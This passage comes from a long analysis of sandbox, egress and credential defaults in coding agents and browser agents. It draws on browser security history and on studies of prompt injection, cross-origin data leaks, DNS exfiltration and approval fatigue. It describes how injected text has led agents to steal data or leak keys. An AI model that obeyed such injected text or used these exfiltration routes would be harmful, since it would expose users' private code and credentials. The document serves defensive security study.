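Egress proxies can enforce these limits more reliably than CSP did. Browsers stop checking the path after a redirect, but a sandboxed program that follows a redirect must send its next request through the proxy again. But the proxy has to decrypt traffic to see the path, and some programs reject the certificate it uses. Customers may have to configure those programs before their builds work.

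Vercel's version is easy to misconfigure. A rule for a path selects the requests that the firewall will modify, forward or answer itself. Requests that match no rule go to the allowed host unchanged. To limit access to one path, the customer has to add a final rule that rejects everything else. A customer who forgets this rule may wrongly believe they have restricted the host. A safer default would reject unmatched requests as soon as a customer names a path, and require an explicit rule to let them through.

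A path rule that blocked Anthropic's file storage would have stopped the upload that Rehberger demonstrated. It would not have solved the account problem, because an ordinary model request also sends text to the account that owns the key in the request. Path rules work best where the path identifies the owner, as a repository's address does on a code host.

### Tying credentials to one account

Vercel and E2B can both add credentials to requests after they leave the sandbox, so code inside it can't steal them. Claude Code's credential masking does much the same. Code can still use an attacker's credentials unless the proxy also replaces or rejects any other credentials, as Cowork's proxy does.

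Vercel still sends a request to the host unchanged if no credential rule matches it. A rule that covers every request to the host should overwrite someone else's key sent in the same header. But the first code example in Vercel's explanation of this feature also allows all other domains, so a customer who copies it protects the keys but lets data be sent anywhere. AWS made the same mistake in its AgentCore samples, which use public network access.

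Claude Code on the web has a better default for GitHub. The developer's real token stays outside the virtual machine, and a dedicated proxy inserts it. The proxy lets the agent push only to its current working branch and use GitHub's API only for repositories attached to the session. A hostile library in the upgrade task therefore could not use this connection to read the company's other private repositories or push code to a stranger's repository. This is close to the gateway the upgrade task needs, and the user does not have to configure it. However, the sandbox also allows a long list of other hosts, which weakens the protection.

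Other secrets do not get this treatment. Claude Code on the web has no dedicated secrets store, and every command in a session can read the environment variables the user has set. Anthropic tells users not to put credentials in those variables. A developer whose tests need a database password must either ignore that advice or run the tests elsewhere.

The program that inserts credentials also has to keep checking where they go. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) describes how Docker's sandbox failed to do this. A developer could approve a third-party add-on, called a kit, to use a key with certain hosts. Docker recorded the approval but did not check the hosts again on later runs, so an updated kit could have the key sent to an attacker's server without another prompt. The logs did not show that Docker had added the key to the request.

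The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* confirms that the real keys could reach the attacker, even though they were kept outside the sandbox to prevent this. Docker released a fix on 30 November 2026. Each approval should cover one credential and one set of hosts, and Docker should ask again if either changes. Broad host patterns create a milder form of the same risk. E2B warns that a credential rule for a whole group of subdomains sends the secret to every matching host the sandbox contacts.

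### Packages from a read-only mirror

Vendors give package downloads as the main reason for their default lists, so an internal mirror could make many of the entries unnecessary, but it helps only if the public registries are also removed. Anthropic's Claude Science application does part of this automatically. When an organisation sets up a mirror for Python packages, for example, the application removes the matching public hosts but keeps GitHub and the registries for other languages. Members can add the removed hosts back, so a company that relies on the mirror to prevent exfiltration would need to lock the list.

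Copilot does not make the replacement automatically, but an organisation can add its mirror for every repository, turn off the recommended list and stop repositories from adding other hosts. This configuration is reasonable for private code, and Copilot still works because GitHub's own hosts remain reachable.

The mirror must be fully read-only for the sandboxes, unlike ChatGPT's shared package service, and should serve only packages that the mirror's maintainers have approved. If it fetches whatever a sandbox requests from the public registry, it becomes another deputy that contacts outside servers for code that cannot contact them itself. Developers will sometimes have to wait for a new version to be approved, but the delay gives others time to discover a malicious release, as happened within hours in the Axios case.

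A small company that can't maintain a mirror could open the network only while the agent installs packages, as Vercel recommends, and close it before the tests run. Vercel's policies can change without a restart, so the upgrade task would not need the fixed setup phase that made it awkward in Codex's cloud. A program outside the sandbox has to make the change. Install scripts would still have network access, so the company should keep secrets out of the sandbox during installation. If the package manager can work without the private source code, the company should add that code only after the network is closed.

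## Browser agents that read across origins

A browser agent starts in the user's own browser rather than in a hosted sandbox, and that browser may already be logged in to an email account, a bank and an employer's systems. If the user asks it to compare three laptops and put the cheapest in a shopping basket, the agent reads pages, clicks and types until it has finished.

The same-origin policy still stops a script on the shop's page from reading the bank's page in such a browser. But it doesn't restrict users, who may copy an account number from one site and paste it into another, and an agent can do the same without the user noticing. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that whatever the agent reads on one page stays in its history, so the agent may later write it on a page from another origin.

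A browser agent can leak data between origins without an attacker. Suppose a page contains a frame from another site, and the user asks the agent to summarise the page and type the summary into a text box on it. If the agent summarises everything it can see, the frame's content goes to the owner of the outer page. Wang and colleagues tested five browsers with built-in agents and found leaks between origins in ordinary use as well as under attack.

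### What seven products could read

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in late January and early February 2026. Each of their test pages had a sentence about the animals that a fictional Alice likes. For example, the outer page mentioned cats, and a frame from another domain mentioned horses. The researchers then asked the agent which animals Alice likes. If the answer included horses, the agent had read across origins. They used other pages to test tabs, password fields and whether the agent would follow a simple instruction written on the page. If an agent did not do what they asked, they repeated the request at least three times in new chats.

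| Product | Reads frames from other origins | Reads tabs from other origins | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
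| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The table records what the agents did, which may be less than the software allows, because a model sometimes declines a permitted action. The researchers let Claude for Chrome act without asking and let Atlas use the user's logins, so the results do not show how either product behaves on its most cautious settings.

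The agents in the first four rows are the riskiest because they can read another site's data and type it somewhere else. Claude for Chrome, a browser extension with access to every site, also ran JavaScript inside a frame from another origin when the researchers asked it to. Claude for Chrome and Atlas in Agent Mode both read passwords that the screen showed only as dots.

Firefox has the most conservative design. Its agent receives only the text that the browser puts into a prompt when the user clicks a button. The user can see this prompt, which leaves out the content of frames. But the agent can't act on the web, so it could not fill the shopping basket.

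### One demonstration and three near misses

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated a complete theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, using a simplified prompt injection. When the user asked for a summary of a hostile page, the agent included text from a cross-origin frame and entered the summary into a form, which sent it to the attacker's server. The attack also worked in the other direction, with a hostile frame taking content from the page around it. This second version is more worrying because sites with private data often prevent other sites from framing them, but many ordinary pages carry third-party advertisements.

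Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the same preconditions, but their models did not follow the simple instructions on the test page. The researchers did not try more persuasive instructions. If an injection succeeded, a hostile page could also make the agent submit a form on another site, much as in cross-site request forgery.

From these results, Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that the same-origin policy can become only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. An attacker who buys an advertisement can read the surrounding page without defeating Site Isolation if the model follows instructions in the ad. Models resist most attempts, but advertising makes attempts cheap, as Jackson and colleagues showed.

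An agent's memory creates a further risk, even without injection. If the user once asked about a phishing page that imitated their bank, the agent may later give them that page's fake phone number as the bank's.

Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies to the researchers' reports. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection, and Anthropic, Mozilla and Perplexity had not replied when the study appeared. OpenAI's reason does not address the study's question, which was what the browser would still protect after an injection succeeded. OpenAI has itself acknowledged that training cannot make a model perfectly resistant to injection.

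The study recommends that users avoid these browsers for now. In a later FAQ, Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise caution instead, particularly with Claude for Chrome.

### Old vulnerabilities in a new place

The security company Trail of Bits reported similar attacks in January 2026, without naming products because the vendors had declined coordinated disclosure. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* divides the system into four trust zones:

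- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state
- third-party servers, where the model usually runs
- browsing origins, meaning the websites, each with its own private data about the user
- the external network, which includes the attacker's pages and files

Stealing data from a website takes three crossings between these zones. Hostile text enters the chat context from the external network, private data enters it from a website, and a request carries that data out. Reliably blocking any one of the three prevents the theft. The researchers also used a fourth kind of crossing, from the chat back into a website, to silently log a user into an attacker-controlled account.

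Trail of Bits compares these attacks with older ones. A document that changes the agent's answers resembles cross-site scripting because both make a program treat someone else's data as instructions. An agent that uses the user's cookies to fetch private pages for an attacker resembles cross-site request forgery. The researchers also exploited old gaps in network rules, using DNS lookups and search queries to get data out of some agents that could contact only approved domains.

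Their main proposal is to extend the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat:

| Origins in the chat | Requests the agent may make |
|---|---|
| None | To any site |
| One | Only to that origin |
| Two or more | None |

The rule is easy to enforce and doesn't depend on the model, but it would end the laptop comparison as soon as the agent read a second shop's page. It would also miss attacks within one site. In one of Trail of Bits' own demonstrations, an Instagram direct message made the agent reveal the user's contacts, which the agent could then have sent through Instagram's chat.

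Wang and colleagues built a milder version called SOPGuard, which asks the user before the agent writes data from one origin into a page of another. It eliminated the leaks in their own benchmark and slowed the browser by 2 to 6%. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, tested SOPGuard against a wider range of attacks, pessimistically assuming that an attacker controls the model as soon as it reads hostile text. Between 53% and 73% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. SOPGuard had no rule against leaks within a site, or against harmful actions that moved no data between sites.

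### Chrome's limits on origins

In December 2025, Google announced a different design, described in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). For each task, the agent proposes origins and a gating function decides which are relevant. The agent may read pages from origins in a read-only set, and may also click and type on pages from origins in a read-writable set. Chrome withholds frames from all other origins, so an unrelated advertisement would never reach the model. The gating function does not see web content, so a hostile page cannot give it instructions directly.

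A web address can carry private data, as image addresses did in chat assistants. Chrome therefore accepts an address written by the model only if it is known and public.

A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives only a description of the action, not the page's contents. Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits certain banking or medical sites or signs in with a saved password. The agent is also supposed to stop before making purchases or sending messages, but Parker promises only that it "will try".

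For the laptop comparison, this design is much safer than an unrestricted agent because the agent can't reach the bank and email account, which are irrelevant to the task. It gives less protection among the relevant sites. A hostile review can appear on a shop's page, which is on an origin the task needs, and the agent can carry data from any readable site to any writable one.

It is unclear whether Google has delivered the whole design. Parker wrote that the first version tracked only the read-writable set. Google launched the agent, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Gemini at about that time and found that it read frames from other origins, which is consistent with Chrome not yet limiting reading.

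*Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the critic, the limit to relevant origins and the pauses before important actions, but does not mention a separate read-only set. Google does not appear to have announced one by early December. Until it does, users should not assume that Chrome hides unrelated frames from the agent.

### Labels that travel with the data

Another approach lets the agent visit many sites but records where each piece of data came from, then checks the record before the agent acts. The 2025 designs CaMeL (Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich) and FIDES (Microsoft) developed this idea.

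CaMeL divides the work between two models. A privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes the plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content but cannot use tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that every value carries a record, which CaMeL calls capabilities, of its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy uses these records to allow or deny it.

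Suppose the user asks CaMeL to email a report to the person named in some meeting notes. Malicious text in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but it might change the recipient's name. If the new recipient isn't one of the report's permitted readers, CaMeL blocks the email.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with comparable task performance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) likewise calls the drop in completed tasks "comparatively modest".

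FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. A combination of two pieces counts as trusted only if both were, and only people who could read both may read the result:

`{Ana, Ben, Cy} ∩ {Ben, Cy, Dee} = {Ben, Cy}`

The agent's context takes the combined label of everything the model has seen, so the label can only become stricter. To avoid restricting the agent too early, FIDES keeps untrusted text in named variables. The agent can pass a variable to a tool or ask a model that has no tools to extract something from it. If the agent reads the text itself, its context becomes untrusted and FIDES blocks certain actions.

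*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policy checks off and none with them on. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
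|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues call the loss modest and emphasise that FIDES beat the ordinary agent under the same checks by 8 percentage points on average. But compared with an unprotected agent, the average score fell from about 84% to 50%, which most users would notice. Some of this loss is by design. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and an attacker could put a false payment order in such a file. Other failures occurred because GPT-4o had trouble with the variables. Using a stronger model, o1, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

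Newer models further shrink the drop in task completion that the defense causes. SPIDES applies the same method to browser agents, labelling individual parts of a page so that a shop's price can count as trusted and a customer's review as untrusted. Across five models from 2026, it completed 67 to 86% of tasks in a network of 28 test websites and blocked every attack. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it completed 86%, compared with about 91% for an unprotected agent. Running costs roughly doubled.

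Website owners have to supply the labels, and they may not do so. Most sites still don't use CSP, and labelling every part of a page is more work than writing one header. SPIDES treats unlabelled content on a site the user trusts as trusted and public. If the owner of a trusted shop doesn't label its reviews, a malicious review is trusted as if it were the shop's own text. Treating unlabelled content as untrusted would be safer but would require more approvals.

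### Code has no origin label

A web page comes from a known address, but a file in a code runtime has only a name and an owner, with no record of who wrote its contents. Test output may also mix the project's own text with text from an unknown outsider. Each of these designs therefore needs some adjustment before it can protect the upgrade task.

Trail of Bits' rule counts every file as a separate origin, so the agent would lose all network access after reading two source files. A more practical version would treat the repository as one origin and each downloaded package as another. The sandbox would then cut network access once the new library was downloaded, much as Codex's cloud service did when it moved from setup to the agent phase. This works well if the remaining steps can run offline.

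Chrome's origin sets could become a list, for each task, of where the agent may read and write. A gating function given only the developer's request might allow reads from the package registry and writes to one branch of one repository. The registry would have to be an internal mirror that accepts nothing from the sandbox to be truly read-only. The critic would help less than it does in a browser. It can flag an unwanted purchase from a description of the click, but the command that runs the tests looks the same whether or not the library is malicious.

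CaMeL and FIDES work best with tools whose effects are predictable, such as sending an email. The effects of a program are not, and SPIDES blocks the browser's code-execution tools altogether for this reason. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWSH*, instead watch what each command does:

1. The command starts in a sandbox with the label of the agent's context.
2. A monitor records the files it opens, an egress proxy records the hosts it contacts, and FLOWSH adds their labels to the command's own.
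3. The proxy checks the current label before it forwards each request.
4. File changes stay in a separate layer until the command ends. FLOWSH then applies them if the policy allows, or asks the user.
5. Each changed file keeps its label, so later sessions inherit the restriction.

The researchers compared FLOWSH with an unrestricted agent and with a standard sandbox modelled on Claude Code's local and cloud settings. They used 17 office tasks and 19 attacks, again assuming that hostile text takes control of the model. In runs that allowed approvals, each system had to request approval for every action it could not guarantee to be safe.

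| Measure | Unrestricted | Standard sandbox | FLOWSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, with approvals | 96.1% | 76.5% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed task | 6.7 | 5.7 | 1.2 |
| Tasks completed, without approvals | 94.1% | 76.5% | 58.8% |
| Successful attacks, without approvals | 100% | 7.7% | 0% |

FLOWSH is clearly better when someone can approve requests, although Kim and colleagues simulated an approver who never makes mistakes. The choice is less obvious for unattended office work, where the standard sandbox completed more tasks. Its only failures were three runs of one attack, which wrote a task file for a code editor. Making that file a protected path would have stopped all three, but not other attacks the study did not try.

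On Terminal-Bench, a set of shell tasks closer to software development, FLOWSH and the standard sandbox scored almost the same without approvals, at 62% and 65% respectively. Runs with FLOWSH were 17 to 34% longer than an unrestricted agent's. It also ends every process when a command finishes, so tasks that needed a server running in the background failed.

Someone still has to decide which sources to trust. In its evaluation, FLOWSH labelled package registries as trusted, and its policy lets private data leave if nothing untrusted has influenced the command. If the developer also labelled the project's files as trusted, a malicious release like the Axios one could send the source code to any host the sandbox did not block. Labelling the registry as untrusted would prevent this with little disruption, because the tests in the upgrade task don't need to send the source code anywhere.

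FLOWSH also gives each host a single label, so a company that uses a shared code host still needs a gateway to its own repository.

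## The vendors' defaults compared, and what the browser record implies for them

The table gives each product's defaults as of early December 2026, unless the first column gives an earlier date. It leaves out browser agents, which act through the websites a user is logged into, and Claude's chat service, whose network default depends on the plan.

| Product | Files it can read | Files it can write | Network | Credentials | Who can widen access | If the sandbox can't start |
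|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local, once the sandbox is on | Most of the computer | Working and temporary directories, except protected paths | No hosts until someone approves them | Readable, including environment variables | The developer, a classifier in auto mode, and some project settings | Commands run without it |
| Codex, local (June 2026) | Most of the computer | The workspace, except protected paths | None | Credential files readable | The user, or a reviewing agent if the user chooses one | Codex refuses the command (on macOS) |
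| Codex cloud, agent phase (mid-2026) | Files supplied for the task | The task's container | None | Removed before this phase | The developer | Nothing runs |
| ChatGPT data analysis (March 2026) | Uploaded files | Its container | None | Connected apps, through ChatGPT | The user, by connecting apps | Nothing runs |
| AWS AgentCore interpreter, Sandbox mode (April 2026) | Uploaded files and whatever its role allows | The session's files and whatever its role allows | S3 only | Temporary credentials for its role | The customer | Nothing runs |
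| Claude Code on the web | The virtual machine, with a copy of the repository | The same | About 200 domains, plus GitHub through a proxy | GitHub token kept outside, other variables readable | The developer | Nothing runs |
| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | The repository | The repository | GitHub's hosts and package sources | Its own access to GitHub | Repository administrators, unless the organisation locks the firewall | Nothing runs |
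| E2B and Vercel Sandbox | Whatever the customer puts in | The same | The whole internet | Whatever the customer puts in | The customer | Nothing runs |

If a hosted sandbox doesn't start, the code can't run, because the sandbox is the machine it runs on. The last column therefore matters mainly on developers' laptops, where an agent can fall back on the ordinary shell. If the sandbox fails to start there, Codex stops, while Claude Code continues without protection, a choice that Dean and colleagues criticised in Java in 1996.

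Settings that widen access can undo a strict default. In Claude Code, an administrator's on/off setting overrides the developer's. But Claude Code merges lists from different settings files, so a developer can add readable folders to the company's list unless the administrator has locked it. Any settings file can also ban reading certain credentials, and no other file can remove that ban. Browsers combine multiple CSP policies in the same way. This is safer when a repository, a developer and a company can all change the settings.

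Codex has a similar protection for companies. It normally ignores permission profiles if an older sandbox setting is still present, but uses them anyway when an administrator supplies a list of allowed profiles.

### The upgrade task under four defaults

Suppose that, during the upgrade task, the agent follows an instruction in the new library's README to collect secrets and send them to an outside server.

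| Default | Installing the library | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Network off (Codex, local) | Codex asks the user | Nothing over the network while the agent stays in the sandbox, but anything the developer can read if the user approves a harmful command outside it |
| Empty list with questions (Claude Code, sandbox on) | Someone has to approve the registry | Source code, SSH keys and the token, through an approved host that accepts uploads or after a mistaken approval |
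| Preset list (Claude Code on the web) | Works without a question | Source code and environment variables, through listed services that strangers can also use |
| Open access (E2B) | Works without a question | Everything in the sandbox, including the source code and token, to any server |

Codex's defaults work best while the agent stays in the sandbox. They are weaker during installations, because the command the user approves may run outside the sandbox. A user who has already approved dozens of harmless installations has little reason to pause at the next one.

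The Claude Code row applies only if the developer has turned the sandbox on. Without the sandbox, an approved command can read any file on the laptop and connect to any server.

The open hosted sandbox has the weakest network rule, but it never held the developer's SSH keys or cloud credentials. If the customer put only public code in it, a thief would find no secrets to steal. A laptop may hold credentials for a dozen other systems, so one mistaken approval there can do more damage than unrestricted network access from a nearly empty virtual machine.

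Keeping the token outside the sandbox, as Claude Code on the web does for GitHub, would help under all four defaults, but it would not determine what the agent is allowed to do with the token. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential does not establish which actions somebody has authorised. Cross-site request forgery exploited the same gap. The proxy that adds the token should therefore also restrict requests, for example by allowing pushes to only one branch.

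### Failures that browsers had already seen

Five kinds of failure recur in the agent products, and each has a browser counterpart:

- Claude Code's proxy approved one host name and reached a different host, which closely matches the mismatch between names and addresses behind DNS rebinding.
- The approved server that passed data on for code in Vercel's sandbox loosely resembles the unsafe hosts in CSP lists, most of which let a hostile script in rather than private data out.
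- AgentCore and ChatGPT blocked connections but left DNS open, an almost exact repeat of HotJava's "no network access" mode.
- ChatGPT's package service exposed one account's data to another, as shared renderers did before Site Isolation, but the match is loose because separate processes would not have closed a service that every container could write to.
- Editor extensions that ran files written by an agent made the mistake Chromium's designers avoided by distrusting renderers, a match that is close in principle and loose in practice.

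The naming and DNS failures are the closest match between browsers and sandboxes because both use the same system to find other machines. Vendors can therefore reuse the browsers' remedy almost unchanged, as Ghosh did by handling all lookups outside the sandbox.

The last match is looser in practice because browser and agent sandboxes pass out different kinds of output. According to Chromium's *The Rule Of 2*, a guideline for the browser's developers, reducing an image to plain pixels in a sandboxed process should remove any malicious content hidden in the original file. Source code can't be made harmless in a similar way. A developer using an agent intends to run the program it wrote, so the remaining choice is where to run it and with what access.

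### Testing four network defaults

The next table shows how the four network defaults would have dealt with failures from the agent products and the Axios attack.

| Failure | Network off | Empty list with questions | Preset list | Open access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A malicious package downloads malware (Axios) | Stopped, unless the user approves the installation | Stopped, if nobody approves the attacker's host | Stopped, if the attacker's host is not listed | Not stopped |
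| An upload to a stranger's account on a trusted host (Claude) | Stopped | Not stopped once someone approves the host | Not stopped if the host is listed | Not stopped |
| An approved server passes data on (Vercel) | Stopped | Not stopped once someone approves the server | Not stopped if the server is listed | Not stopped |
| Data leaves in DNS lookups (AgentCore, ChatGPT) | Stopped only if the rule covers DNS | The same | The same | Not stopped |
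| Accounts share a writable service (ChatGPT) | Stopped only if the rule covers internal services | The same | The same | Not stopped |
| A program outside the sandbox runs a file the agent wrote (Cursor) | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Switching the network off prevents most of these thefts, provided that this also blocks DNS and access to the vendor's internal services. No network rule prevents the Cursor case, so a sandbox also needs protected paths, and programs outside it have to treat the agent's files as untrusted.

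An empty allowlist with approval prompts starts out just as strict and loosens each time the developer permanently approves a destination. After a few weeks it is a short list chosen by one person. The CSP study found very short lists fairly safe, so this default can work well if the developer had a good reason for each entry. Its weakness is that software may misinterpret an empty list. Claude Code's sandbox library once treated an empty list as permission to connect anywhere. Similarly, updating a running E2B sandbox with an empty set of network rules clears all the existing ones.

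Preset lists let the upgrade task run without interruption, but they are much longer than the lists that failed in the CSP study. That study measured a different danger, but each extra host is still another service that somebody has to understand, and the developer using the preset didn't choose any of them.

Open access stops none of these failures, so it suits only a sandbox that contains nothing private.

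Browser security history also shows how much the vendor's default matters. Most sites still lack CSP, which their owners have to set up, while Chrome's SameSite default protected sites whose owners had done nothing. A sandbox that stays off until a developer enables it in a menu will probably spread as slowly as CSP. For commands that run code, this favours Codex's local default, a sandbox that is on from the start and has no network access.

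Neither local product restricts file reading by default as strictly as browsers do. A Chromium renderer gets only the files the user selects, while commands in Claude Code and Codex can read most files on the computer. Both products have settings that restrict reading. Making those settings the default would break tools that expect a configuration file in the home directory, and developers would have to allow some of these files by hand. That inconvenience seems justified because the restriction would keep a library's tests from reading SSH keys.

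### When a closed network gets in the way

Developers who run into a closed network may open it, as UT Austin's sample Codex configuration did. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in the mode that skips permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. These figures concern prompts, but people may treat a network rule that keeps interrupting them the same way. If most users turn off a strict default, a looser one could protect more people.

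A separate setup phase, which installs packages before network access is cut off, resolves much of this objection. It protects private code and secrets only if they are added after the cutoff or if the installation process cannot read them.

If the agent discovers halfway through a task that it needs another library, an internal package mirror works better because it can stay reachable throughout. Maintaining one is reasonable for a company with fifty developers but perhaps too much work for a freelancer, who could open the network for each installation instead.

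Some work will still fail, such as tests that call a live payment service, because neither a mirror nor a setup phase provides access to it. The developer then has to allow one more host, preferably with a test account that has no access to real money.

How the sandbox reports a blocked connection also affects whether people keep the restriction. Claude Code gives the agent the name of the blocked host, so the developer can allow only that host. In E2B's sandboxes, a blocked connection can look successful from the inside even though no data reaches the destination. A developer who sees only that an installation hangs may allow all network access to find out why.

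### What happens when a sandbox asks

Every default except open access eventually requires somebody to approve something, so its safety depends partly on how well people make those decisions. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied an early version of this problem in *Android Permissions*. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before installing it, and the user could accept them all or cancel. They surveyed 308 users and watched 25 others install apps in a laboratory.

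In both groups, only 17% paid attention to permissions during an installation. Among laboratory participants, 42% did not know that permissions existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. But a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a specific occasion when permissions had led them to cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues suggested that the minority helped by the warnings might protect others by writing reviews.

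Android later let users grant permissions one at a time. Browsers do much the same, usually asking when a site tries to use something such as the camera or, since 2025, the local network. Narrower questions are easier to judge, but people still get used to them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites browser research showing that wording and design affect how people respond, and that people pay less attention to repeated warnings. Sites also teach their users to click through prompts, as Okta did when its login software needed local network access.

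Coding agents ask for permission far more often than browsers do. Anthropic tested the effect of this frequent prompting with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding project without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked the same commands 89% of the time. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

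Anthropic had a commercial reason to show that its classifier beats people. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and developers working on their employer's systems might have been more careful. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the stakes were just as artificial at the beginning.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who did not. Awareness alone evidently does not make people read prompts. The survey can't establish why the aware developers did worse, but heavy users may hear about more incidents.

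Standing rules seem an obvious way to ask users for permission less often. For instance, a user could decide once that an agent may never delete anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and automated review. The 113 participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

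The standing rules did worst, blocking 20 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Participants could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. They approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead under the rules.

Approving each action worked better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's test. Eighteen prompts may have been too few to wear people down, and Yan's participants were judging everyday matters such as purchases and emails, not shell commands. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but they give little support to a default that asks developers to approve every command for hours.

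Repeated approval is also a poor basis for a permanent permission. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that a string of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A "never ask again" button tends to attract users who have stopped reading the prompts. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users who reject a command indicate whether the agent should try another way or abandon the whole approach, since they may want either.

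People examine some questions more closely than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan appears once and describes the work in the user's own terms. For the upgrade task, a sandbox could ask at the start whether the agent may use the package registry and push to one branch, then refuse anything else without asking again.

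A classifier does not get tired, but it can still make mistakes. Willison described tests in August 2026 in which auto mode's classifier allowed an agent to start malware and then, in a few runs, blocked the agent's attempt to stop it. He concluded that unattended agents need a sandbox with restricted egress and no access to home directories, SSH keys or cloud credentials. Automated review works better as a second check on the few requests that cross the sandbox's boundary.

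### Two rules about combining risks

Chromium's Rule of 2 limits how much risk a single piece of code may combine. Willison, in *Chromium Docs*, dates it to 2019. Code that handles data from the internet may have at most two of these properties:

- untrustworthy inputs
- an unsafe implementation language
- high privilege

Chromium's security team generally refuses new features that combine untrusted input, an unsafe language and high privilege. An unsafe language is one like C++, in which a programming mistake can let an attacker corrupt the program's memory. High-privilege code includes the browser process, which can do whatever the user can. To make such a feature acceptable, the developer can rewrite the code in a safer language, move it into a sandbox, or accept only data that can be shown to come from a trusted company.

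In another document, Chromium's developers acknowledge that the rule prevents some features from shipping. Some older code breaks the rule. On Windows, for instance, the process that handles network traffic is written in C++ and has no sandbox by default.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, adapts the idea to agents. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

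- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

Meta says an agent should not work autonomously on a task that needs all three. A person has to approve its actions, or the designer has to find another reliable check.

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule and gave evidence for its premise that detection can't be relied on. A group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, adapting its attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although success rates near zero had originally been reported for the majority.

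Models have become more resistant since then. In a July 2026 evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempted attacks succeeded against its newer models in auto mode. But the testers had optimised those attacks against an older model, so the result is weaker evidence of how the newer models would resist an attacker who studied them.

The upgrade task has all three of Meta's properties, because the agent reads a stranger's README, works on private code and can send data out. Meta's example of a coding agent keeps the second and third properties but removes the first by filtering what the agent reads according to who wrote it. That suits work on a company's internal code but not the upgrade task, whose purpose is to bring in a stranger's library.

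Meta also allows an agent's properties to change during a session. An agent can start with internet access and no private data, then permanently lose its outside connection before it gets access to internal systems. This is the reasoning behind a separate setup phase. But the agent can still edit files after the network closes, and those edits count as changing state if someone later runs the files on a connected machine. Read strictly, Meta's rule would require a person to review the edits first, which is good practice for code from an unfamiliar library in any case.

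Willison later updated *New prompt injection papers* to point out a flaw in the rule. Meta's diagram labels an agent "safe" if it reads untrustworthy inputs and can change state but has no access to private data. Such an agent can still do harm if an attacker controls what it changes. In the upgrade task, it could alter a test that later runs with the developer's full access. Willison added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

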